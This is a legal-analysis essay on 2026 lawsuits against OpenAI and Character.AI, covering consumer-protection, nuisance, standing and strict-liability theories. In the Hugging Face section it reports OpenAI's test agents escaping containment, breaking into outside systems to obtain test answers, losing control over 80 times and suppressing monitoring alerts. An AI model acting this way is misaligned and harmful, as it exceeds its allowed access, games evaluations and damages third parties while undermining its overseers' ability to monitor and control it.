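The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out its legal theories in ten counts over 83 pages. Four counts, under Florida's consumer-protection statute, accuse OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and of collecting data from children under 13. Five are tort claims for negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict product liability, and fraud, and the last is for public nuisance. Nine of the ten counts also name Sam Altman personally, alleging that he pushed GPT-4o to release without enough safety review.

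The October suits make similar allegations that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Some also cite the runaway agents. Kobach described models that hacked other companies and wrote themselves instructions, and Idaho told its court that the public now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

Arkansas is suing under its deceptive-practices act and a children's online privacy act that it passed in 2025. Nebraska is using a code for designing online services for children, which it also passed in 2025. The suits therefore partly support Khan's view that existing law is enough to begin with, but they are also some evidence that legislators had to add to it.

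The states' best claim is that OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and Florida says the company knew, or should have known, that this was false. The advertisement is specific, concerns danger to the user, and is something parents would rely on. A federal case built on a promise to test models for hacking ability would have none of these advantages. If internal records show that staff warned of the danger before the advertisement ran, OpenAI will have difficulty defending itself before a jury.

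OpenAI denies that it neglected children. After Florida sued, the company pointed to an age-prediction tool, parental controls and a more protective default for users whose age it is unsure of, as the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reported. In August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the allegations may date from before that release, though the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections do not work as intended. A later improvement would not excuse earlier deception, but it would make it harder for the states to persuade a judge that an urgent order is necessary.

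### Penalties without a warning

Most state consumer statutes, unlike Section 5, let an attorney general seek a penalty for a first violation. The state often has to show that the violation was wilful. Florida's standard for this is fairly low, because a violation counts as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Arkansas is seeking the same amount, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

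West Virginia's maximum is lower, at $5,000 for each violation in a repeated and wilful course of conduct. If a court found that OpenAI had deceived 100,000 West Virginians, about one resident in eighteen, and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and sales have grown since, so the penalty would equal at most about nine days of revenue. The maximum could be much higher in a larger state. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users there, and if a court counted one violation for each of only one million users, at $10,000 each, the maximum would be $10 billion.

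Judges rarely impose the maximum, and they disagree about what counts as a violation. In 2012 an Arkansas judge fined a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary about $1.2 billion over its marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic drug. Nearly all of that came from counting each of some 239,000 prescriptions as a violation of the state's Medicaid fraud law. The judge also counted 4,569 letters to doctors as violations of the consumer statute that Arkansas is now using against OpenAI, for a penalty of about $11 million. The state's supreme court threw out both penalties in 2014. Iowa's legislature has limited the count by statute. A company can owe up to $40,000 per violation there, but repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself multiply the violations.

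Penalties of this kind grow with the number of people a company has misled and depend little on how much harm results. A developer that misleads ten million subscribers about homework help could owe more than one whose escaped agent shuts down a hospital network. These penalties are therefore poorly suited to frontier risk, even when they are large.

### Why the cases are in state court

Companies generally prefer federal court, where they can often combine similar suits before one judge, but they cannot easily move a case there if a state brought it. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen, so the defendant has to show that the complaint raises a question of federal law.

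Florida drafted its complaint to keep the case in state court. One count draws on the federal children's privacy statute, but the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim and uses the federal standard only to show what Florida law should regard as unfair. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* described the company as fighting to keep it away from a state jury. In September a federal judge sent it back (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That is the only significant ruling known so far in any of these suits, and it concerns only where the case belongs. It helps the eight states that sued later, because they also sued under state law.

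OpenAI must defend itself in separate courts, before local juries, under statutes that differ in important details. Florida's complaint offers two definitions of an unfair practice. One resembles the modern federal test, which requires substantial injury. The other comes from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision and covers conduct that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious". The FTC once applied a similar standard but abandoned it. If a Florida judge accepts the older test, the state could argue that racing to build dangerous models is unfair because it is bad for the public, an argument the FTC can no longer make. OpenAI will reply that Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to federal interpretations, and that the older wording is too vague for a company to know what it prohibits.

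Limited money and staff constrain the states less than the size of their consumer offices suggests, because private firms can help. Lawyers from Keller Postman, a private plaintiffs' firm, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. Attorneys general also relied on outside firms in the tobacco and opioid cases. These firms often take a share of what the state recovers, so they have more reason to pursue a large payment than an order about research.

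### OpenAI's defences to the chatbot claims

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, which is why a person defamed on a social network usually has to sue the author of the post. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so to use this defence OpenAI would have to argue that the content really comes from the user's prompt or from the text on which it trained the model. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect what an AI generates itself. The defence is stronger when ChatGPT passes on a web page it has just found. It would not help against claims about OpenAI's own advertising.

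Free speech is a more serious defence. The First Amendment protects a great deal of bad advice, though not misleading advertisements. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's answers deserve similar treatment, particularly since users also have a right to receive information.

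The states have tried to avoid this by suing over design. Florida objects to the memory that makes ChatGPT seem to know its user, its claims to human feelings, and features that prolong conversations, none of which an encyclopedia has. The distinction is reasonable but will be difficult to apply, because a chatbot's design consists largely of choices about what it will say.

Causation matters less in these suits than in private ones. In a private suit over a death, the family must prove that the chatbot contributed to it, which is hard because deaths and shootings have many causes. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", referring to the Florida State University killings, in which the accused gunman had used the chatbot. An attorney general who seeks a penalty for deception generally has to prove only that the company's statements were likely to mislead.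 Florida has also sued for negligence and product liability, which require proof of causation, and those counts are more likely to fail than its consumer claims.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community, such as a blocked highway, a polluted river or a factory that fills a town with fumes. A government can ask a court for abatement, an order that the defendant stop the nuisance and often pay to clean it up. The government doesn't have to prove what happened to each victim, which makes the theory attractive when a company has done a little harm to many people.

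Kobach compared the OpenAI suits with the cases against tobacco and opioid companies. The opioid cases better show what nuisance law can do. States, counties and cities argued that drug makers, distributors and pharmacies had created a nuisance by flooding communities with addictive painkillers. The defendants agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion in total, but the results in court were much less consistent.

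Oklahoma won the first opioid trial in 2019, when a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million, which he later cut to $465 million. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that nuisance law does not cover the making and selling of a lawful product, and stressed that the company had no control over its pills after selling them. In Ohio, two counties won $650 million from three pharmacy chains in 2022, but the state's supreme court decided in 2024 that a product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims of this kind. But in San Francisco's case, a federal judge found Walgreens liable in 2022, and the company settled for $230 million.

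West Virginia's experience with opioid litigation is the most relevant because it is one of the eight states suing OpenAI. In 2022, after a long trial, a federal judge rejected a nuisance claim by the city of Huntington and its county against three opioid distributors. A federal appeals court revived the case in October 2025. The state's supreme court had declined to say whether West Virginia's nuisance law covers such claims, so the lawsuit against OpenAI may be the one that settles how far that law extends.

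OpenAI is in a weaker position than Johnson & Johnson was in one respect, because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT and can change the chatbot's behavior overnight for every user in a state. The Oklahoma court's reasoning about pills therefore does not carry over. OpenAI has the stronger argument on whether the harm is public. A teenager who receives harmful advice suffers a private injury, and a thousand such injuries do not necessarily add up to an invasion of a public right. Florida tries to address this with a broad definition that includes any "harm to public health".

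Runaway agents are closer to the traditional idea of a public nuisance, since everyone uses the internet and an agent that breaks into strangers' computers resembles fumes drifting from a factory. California bases its November suit on this theory. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state will try to show that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. California is not asking for a ban on building AI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

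### The demand about self-improving models

Arkansas is asking for a halt to tests of OpenAI's strongest models until independent monitors have verified the company's safeguards. It is also seeking a ban on self-improving models that would be lifted only if OpenAI demonstrated that such models are aligned with human values. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists the ban among the demands of the suits generally, but Stan and TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attribute it to Arkansas.

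Florida made a similar request on 28 September, asking for a temporary injunction against developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Its lawyers cited Altman's own calls for a slowdown and called this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI answered that it had paused training of its most capable models the previous Friday and would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reported.

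These requests are the closest existing consumer litigation comes to a remedy for catastrophic or existential harm because, if granted, they would take effect before the harm occurred. An attorney general does not have to show the kind of injury that a private plaintiff must. According to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026), Florida also argues that it need not prove irreparable harm, which is normally the hardest part of winning an emergency order.

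It is doubtful that a consumer court has the power to grant these requests. An injunction should fit the violation behind it. If OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop making the false claims, warn users and perhaps keep younger children out, but that deception would not justify banning a type of research. The Florida statute also applies only to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or distributing something of value, and OpenAI neither offers nor distributes an experimental model that it has shown to nobody. Florida could point out that OpenAI trains its models on customers' conversations by default, so its research uses data collected from consumers. That argument might support an order about the data, but it gives much less support for an order restricting self-improvement research.

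Nuisance law gives Arkansas a better foundation, because judges have sometimes stopped dangerous activities before anyone was hurt. In Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste site over an abandoned coal mine and dig up the chemicals, even though the site had a state permit and the expected disaster had not happened. The court considered a high probability of serious harm sufficient. A state could bring comparable evidence about escaped agents, since OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. Proving that self-improving models will probably cause a disaster would be much harder, so nuisance law may not cover a small chance of extinction, just as the strict reading of "likely" in the FTC's unfairness test does not.

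Geography is another obstacle. Arkansas can regulate what OpenAI sells to Arkansans, but OpenAI does its research elsewhere. A county judge might therefore bar the company from offering self-improved models in the state. OpenAI could obey and still build the models, so the order would not reduce the risk of losing control of them.

If the court granted the order, it would have to decide what counts as "models that improve themselves," a phrase with no settled definition. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its engineers had used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug that model's own training. An order that covered this practice would shut down much of the company's ordinary engineering, while an order limited to models that retrain themselves without any human involvement might cover nothing that OpenAI currently does. The statute would not help a judge choose a definition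 between these two.

"Aligned with human values" is a worse condition. People disagree about values, and nobody has a test that could show that a model will act on the right ones in situations it has not yet met. California's lawyers cite OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If OpenAI cannot reliably monitor its models, it cannot prove their alignment to a court either, and the condition would amount to an indefinite ban. Some people want such a ban, but a judge who intended one would have to say so, because a company that can be fined for contempt is entitled to know what it must do. A court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, which was less vague than this condition.

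Arkansas could solve part of this problem by asking for narrower court orders. A court could require OpenAI to get a named person's approval before a model changes its own training code, to keep complete logs, or to keep test machines off the internet. Outsiders could check compliance with each of these orders. They wouldn't guarantee alignment, but each addresses a way the company could lose control of a model.

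A judge would still need someone to do the checking. The government's antitrust case against Microsoft offers a precedent. The 2002 decree that ended the case created a technical committee of three experts, who had access to Microsoft's source code and monitored its compliance until 2011. Their job was manageable because the decree listed what Microsoft had to do, such as disclosing how its software communicated with other programs. The monitors in Arkansas would have to decide for themselves whether safeguards against a poorly understood danger were good enough. The court would then be running a licensing system for one company, with standards written by the experts it had appointed.

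OpenAI has already opposed a similar request. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (todayheadline), he reports that OpenAI first responded by calling the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. The political question doctrine is weaker against a state enforcing its own statutes in its own courts. But the concern about courts making policy is a good one, and the Oklahoma court shared it when it refused to let a nuisance suit make drug policy. An order would also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Google could continue the same research, so a judge weighing the public interest would have to consider whether the ban made anyone safer.

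Most state suits against technology companies end in settlement, and these may too. Arab News cites the $18 billion settlement of August 2026, in which Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI would probably focus on age checks, warnings, crisis responses and money, and the states would likely drop their demand for a ban on self-improving models. In return, OpenAI might accept outside monitoring of its most dangerous tests and a duty to report escapes promptly. In a settlement, the states would not have to persuade a judge that a consumer statute requires either measure.

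## The Hugging Face break-in and who can sue over it

Existing law is hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, even though OpenAI has admitted that its agents did it and can pay for the damage, and the victim is a business that can afford lawyers. Hugging Face does not want to sue, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anybody intended a crime, and the nonprofits that have sued were not themselves broken into.

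### What OpenAI disclosed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

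At the end of July, OpenAI added to its account that the models had entered four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests, with no sign of wider damage to those services. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that the agents had obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and had copied some private test material into a public dataset. They had also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company. The incident did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers.

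In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also visited US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The models read public information but did not reach private information or accounts, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. California alleges that OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, IBTimes UK reports. Altman still considers the Hugging Face attack the most serious case. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed unauthorised access during their own tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

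### Why the victim has not sued

Hugging Face has good claims. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim sue over unauthorised access that costs it at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating a breach counts towards that sum. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act gives the computer's owner a similar right. However, both statutes require proof that the defendant acted intentionally or knowingly, and the federal one expressly rules out suits over negligent software design.

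Ordinary negligence would suit the facts better. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in containing its agents, and OpenAI has supplied much of the evidence. It acknowledged in its August account that one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of that finding, so the tests resumed, and the break-in followed within days. California's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They also point out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

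California courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial losses. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because the gas had injured neither the owners nor their property. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different because the agents interfered with its own systems, but a start-up that lost a week's work because Hugging Face was repairing those systems probably could not make that argument.

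None of this matters if Hugging Face doesn't sue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the company indicated it would not, according to Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded the nonprofit that did sue. Khan had predicted this, citing Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face. There are also more ordinary reasons not to sue. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security staff access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

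Hugging Face's legal claims will survive its sale to Nvidia. The time limit for suing is two years under the federal hacking statute and three under California's, so Nvidia could in theory sue through Hugging Face in 2028. It has little reason to, since it sells chips to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have compensated Hugging Face privately. That would deter carelessness to some extent, but other developers would not learn what an escape costs.

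### Computer-crime law and the missing intent

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* asks what happened to that report, since the agents' actions would have been a crime if a person had done the same, or if anyone at OpenAI had intended the agents to go near Hugging Face.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is hard to apply here because its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. For some offences involving damage, a prosecutor need only prove that the intruder caused the damage recklessly, or even by accident, but the access itself must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and nobody has produced evidence that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

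Courts judge a company's intent by what its employees knew and wanted while doing their jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint in that suit cites a finding by METR that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". An employee's email in those words would be strong evidence of a crime. But no court is known to have treated a model's output as its owner's state of mind, and a criminal court is unlikely to be the first, because judges resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Ferguson's view that agents are tools would make the intrusion OpenAI's own act, but it wouldn't establish that OpenAI intended it.

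Prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness in place of knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case that criminal courts have since followed, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The warning that got lost between May and July looks more like poor communication than wilful blindness. But if OpenAI ran the same test with the same weaknesses in 2027, its managers could hardly claim that the risk of another escape had not occurred to them.

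Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, finds a similar gap in the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. Many American states already punish reckless endangerment, but generally only when someone creates a danger of death or serious injury. Those laws might cover an agent that disabled a hospital's computers, but they would not cover one that copied test answers.

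### The nonprofits' suits

Whitmer's organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. As far as LASST knew, it had not been hacked. Whitmer said that after Hugging Face declined to act, he thought it important that "somebody do it".

Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue under California's hacking statute, so LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its "unlawful" branch lets a plaintiff enforce almost any other statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused agents to access them, took data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", all of which the hacking statute prohibits. If so, OpenAI engaged in an unlawful business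 practice that someone other than the victim can challenge.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section stops a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is valuable for people injured by AI agents, but it may help LASST less than it hopes. It removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can deny that it knew about the intrusion without blaming the agents. The rule also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents did nothing directly to LASST.

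Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), where the association had spent staff time helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. The court held that this was enough if the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and did not spend the time preparing to sue. OpenAI will presumably argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work. That is a reasonable argument, but many of the medical association's activities were also part of its normal work.

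The order LASST wants may be the weakest part of its case. LASST seeks no money, but asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The July break-in would not clearly have violated such an order, because OpenAI says it did not know about it. LASST also wants changes to what it considers unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. An order requiring specific safeguards would do more good than a general ban on hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and there is no known ruling yet.

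On 12 November a larger group, made up of the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they want an order stopping the companies from developing more advanced models.

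Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. But a private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. Extinction would injure everybody in the same way, so the size of the danger doesn't give the nonprofits a special injury. They would have to rely on a smaller injury, such as the money they have spent responding to AI incidents.

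### Suing before the disaster

In September, Kang (2026) asked whether anyone can sue to stop a real risk before disaster strikes. In federal court, the answer is usually no. The Constitution limits federal judges to actual "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has read this to require standing, which means a plaintiff must show an injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would help.

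Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013) shows how strict the rule on future injury can be. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". It depended on a chain of events, including the government choosing to target their contacts, a special court approving it, and the interception succeeding. Some of the plaintiffs had spent money travelling to hold conversations in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm.

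A suit over an AI catastrophe depends on a longer chain of events. The company must build a sufficiently capable model, the model must escape or turn to harmful ends, other defences must fail, and the plaintiff must be among those hurt. The plaintiffs could cite executives' estimates of the danger, and according to a footnote in Clapper, a "substantial risk" has sometimes been enough for standing. Even so, it would be hard to call an injury imminent on the basis of a one-in-four chance of disaster at an unspecified date.

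TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) also closed off most claims for damages based only on a risk of harm. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people in its files as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, again by five to four, that those 1,853 had standing to seek damages for the error. The other 6,332 did not, because a misleading file that nobody outside the company had read had not hurt them. The Court added that a serious and imminent risk could justify an injunction, but generally not damages unless the risk came true or caused some other concrete harm. People whose data was on a server that OpenAI's agents could have opened, but did not, are in much the same position as the 6,332.

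Federal courts also don't accept LASST's kind of injury as grounds to sue. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by diverting resources to oppose a defendant's conduct. But this does not necessarily help OpenAI, because state courts set their own rules on who may sue. If OpenAI moved the LASST case to a federal court that found no standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

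Some future harms pass the federal test for standing. In Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010), farmers who grew conventional alfalfa feared that a genetically engineered variety would spread into their crops. The Court found that they had standing because the risk was substantial and already required them to test their seed. A company that hosts the answers to hacking tests could make a similar argument about escaped AI agents by identifying the likely intruder and target and showing what it had spent on extra security. That could support an order about containment, but not one meant to prevent a world-ending catastrophe.

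Judges already act early when the threat is specific. In April a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked after his former girlfriend said he had used it to harass her and would do so again, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* compares tort law to releasing AI models gradually, since both let a society learn from harms that have occurred, but the comparison holds only for ordinary harms.

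### What a state can do instead

Attorneys general do not need a private injury to sue, but the Iowa Attorney General's Office still joined a coalition of states in asserting that OpenAI's failure to ensure safety poses "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states", wording that closely resembles the federal test for standing. California did not need to claim imminent harm when it sued on 16 November, because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce the Unfair Competition Law and sue over public nuisances in the state's name.

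Unlike LASST, the state can also demand documents before it sues. But Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and would not describe all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is accurate, nobody outside the company yet knows how often its agents have escaped, and only a court is likely to force an answer.

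In California's case, the injunction matters far more than the money. The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a judge counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, or $1.75 million if the judge counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. To obtain a large sum, the state would have to count misleading statements to the public as violations or recover profits that OpenAI made from the unlawful conduct, and it is hard to say what profit a failed hacking test produced.

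### Strict liability for things that escape

Tort law has an old rule for dangerous things that escape. In the 1860s John Rylands, an English mill owner, had a reservoir built above disused mine shafts, and the water burst through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless, though his contractors had. In 1866 Justice Blackburn ruled that someone who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his own peril. The House of Lords agreed in Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), and Lord Cairns added that the rule applies only to "non-natural" uses of land.

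The resemblance to an escaped AI agent is obvious, but modern English courts have confined the rule to damage to land and things on it, which would exclude Hugging Face. American courts developed the idea into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting with explosives is the standard example. Many use a test that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1977. A judge weighs together the likelihood of harm, its severity, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the activity is in common usage, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

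Much depends on how the activity is described. The most reasonable description is running highly capable agents in tests of hacking ability with their normal safeguards off. "Developing AI" is too broad, and "causing the Hugging Face incident" is too narrow because the legal test concerns types of activity.

To show that harm was likely, the plaintiff could point to the 80 losses of control. OpenAI would reply that most of them did little or no harm and that it has found nothing else as severe as Hugging Face. The plaintiff has the stronger argument here, because the legal test is the risk of "some harm". The severity of the harm is more speculative. The known damage is modest, but the same skills would work against a hospital or a water company, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Whether a judge finds the harm moderate or great will depend on whether they consider only the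 record or also what the activity could do.

Whether reasonable care would eliminate the risk is likely to be the decisive question, and each side's account of the attack could hurt its own case. In Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. Bonta's case resembles that one, since he calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. If he is right, OpenAI was negligent and strict liability adds little. OpenAI describes the problem as one that every major AI laboratory has found. If that is true, ordinary care may not be enough to contain these agents, which is a reason to impose strict liability. A plaintiff can, and probably should, argue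 negligence and strict liability in the alternative.

The common-usage factor favours OpenAI because more than a billion people use AI, and courts generally refuse to impose strict liability for things that most people do. That is why it doesn't apply to ordinary driving, although cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Similarly, American lawyers once classed flying as ultrahazardous, but as it became ordinary, many courts went back to requiring proof of negligence, even for damage on the ground.

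But testing an unreleased model's ability to attack computers is a different activity from using a chatbot. In Luthringer v. Moore (1948), a fumigator's poison gas seeped into a neighbouring shop and injured a worker there. California's supreme court imposed strict liability, reasoning that although fumigators might commonly use the gas, they were few and their work was specialised. Only a handful of companies test frontier models for hacking ability. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and under the court's reasoning the common-usage factor should count only weakly against strict liability for these tests, though it would count heavily against strict liability for releasing a chatbot.

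Location matters less, because the factor originated in disputes about land. A quarry may blast in the desert but not in a city. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is whether its computer can reach the internet, and running a test on one that can is like blasting in a city. On the value of the activity, OpenAI would emphasise that it runs these tests to learn which safeguards its models need. This is a strong argument for allowing the tests, but a weaker one for making Hugging Face bear the resulting losses.

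Even if the activity qualified, the rule might not cover Hugging Face's losses. The 1977 test concerns harm to people, land and physical belongings, and a later version, published in 2010, requires a risk of physical harm. Hugging Face lost data, secrecy and working time, so the only serious escape so far does not fit the rule, though an agent that shut down a power station easily would.

### Whether courts should extend it

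Strict liability has two advantages over negligence for activities like these. The victim would not need to prove what reasonable care means in a field that has few settled practices and where the evidence is on the defendant's computers. It would also make the company consider whether to run a test at all. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may run too many tests. Gabriel Weil makes a related argument for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

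There are also serious objections to strict liability. Negligence would probably be enough for the Hugging Face break-in if the victim sued, and strict liability does nothing when a victim chooses not to sue. It also applies only after the harm, however broadly courts define the activities it covers. No court is known to have applied it to an AI system, so a developer deciding today how much to spend on containment would give it little weight.

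Strict liability for hacking tests could also discourage developers from running them, and these tests are how developers find out that a model is dangerous. If courts imposed strict liability on the tests but only negligence on public releases, a company could reduce its exposure by testing less and releasing the model anyway. To avoid that, courts would have to apply strict liability to releases too, and OpenAI's best argument against doing so would be that a billion people already use these products.

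## The Character.AI deaths and the company's bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies for wrongful death after her son died. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which people talk to characters played by a language model. Because she had lost her own son, Garcia did not have the standing problems that the nonprofits suing over the Hugging Face break-in have. Character Technologies was never a frontier developer, but its later bankruptcy is the best available evidence of what injured people can collect from an AI company that runs out of money.

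### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. For months he had been talking to a chatbot named after the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. According to court documents reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), the bot encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death.

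Garcia sued that October in federal court, naming the company, Google and the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company and had recently returned. She and other families brought claims that included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability (Fortune, 2026). Much of her case concerned the app's design. She told Congress that the app had no way to protect her son or to alert an adult when a teenager was spending too much time on it, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

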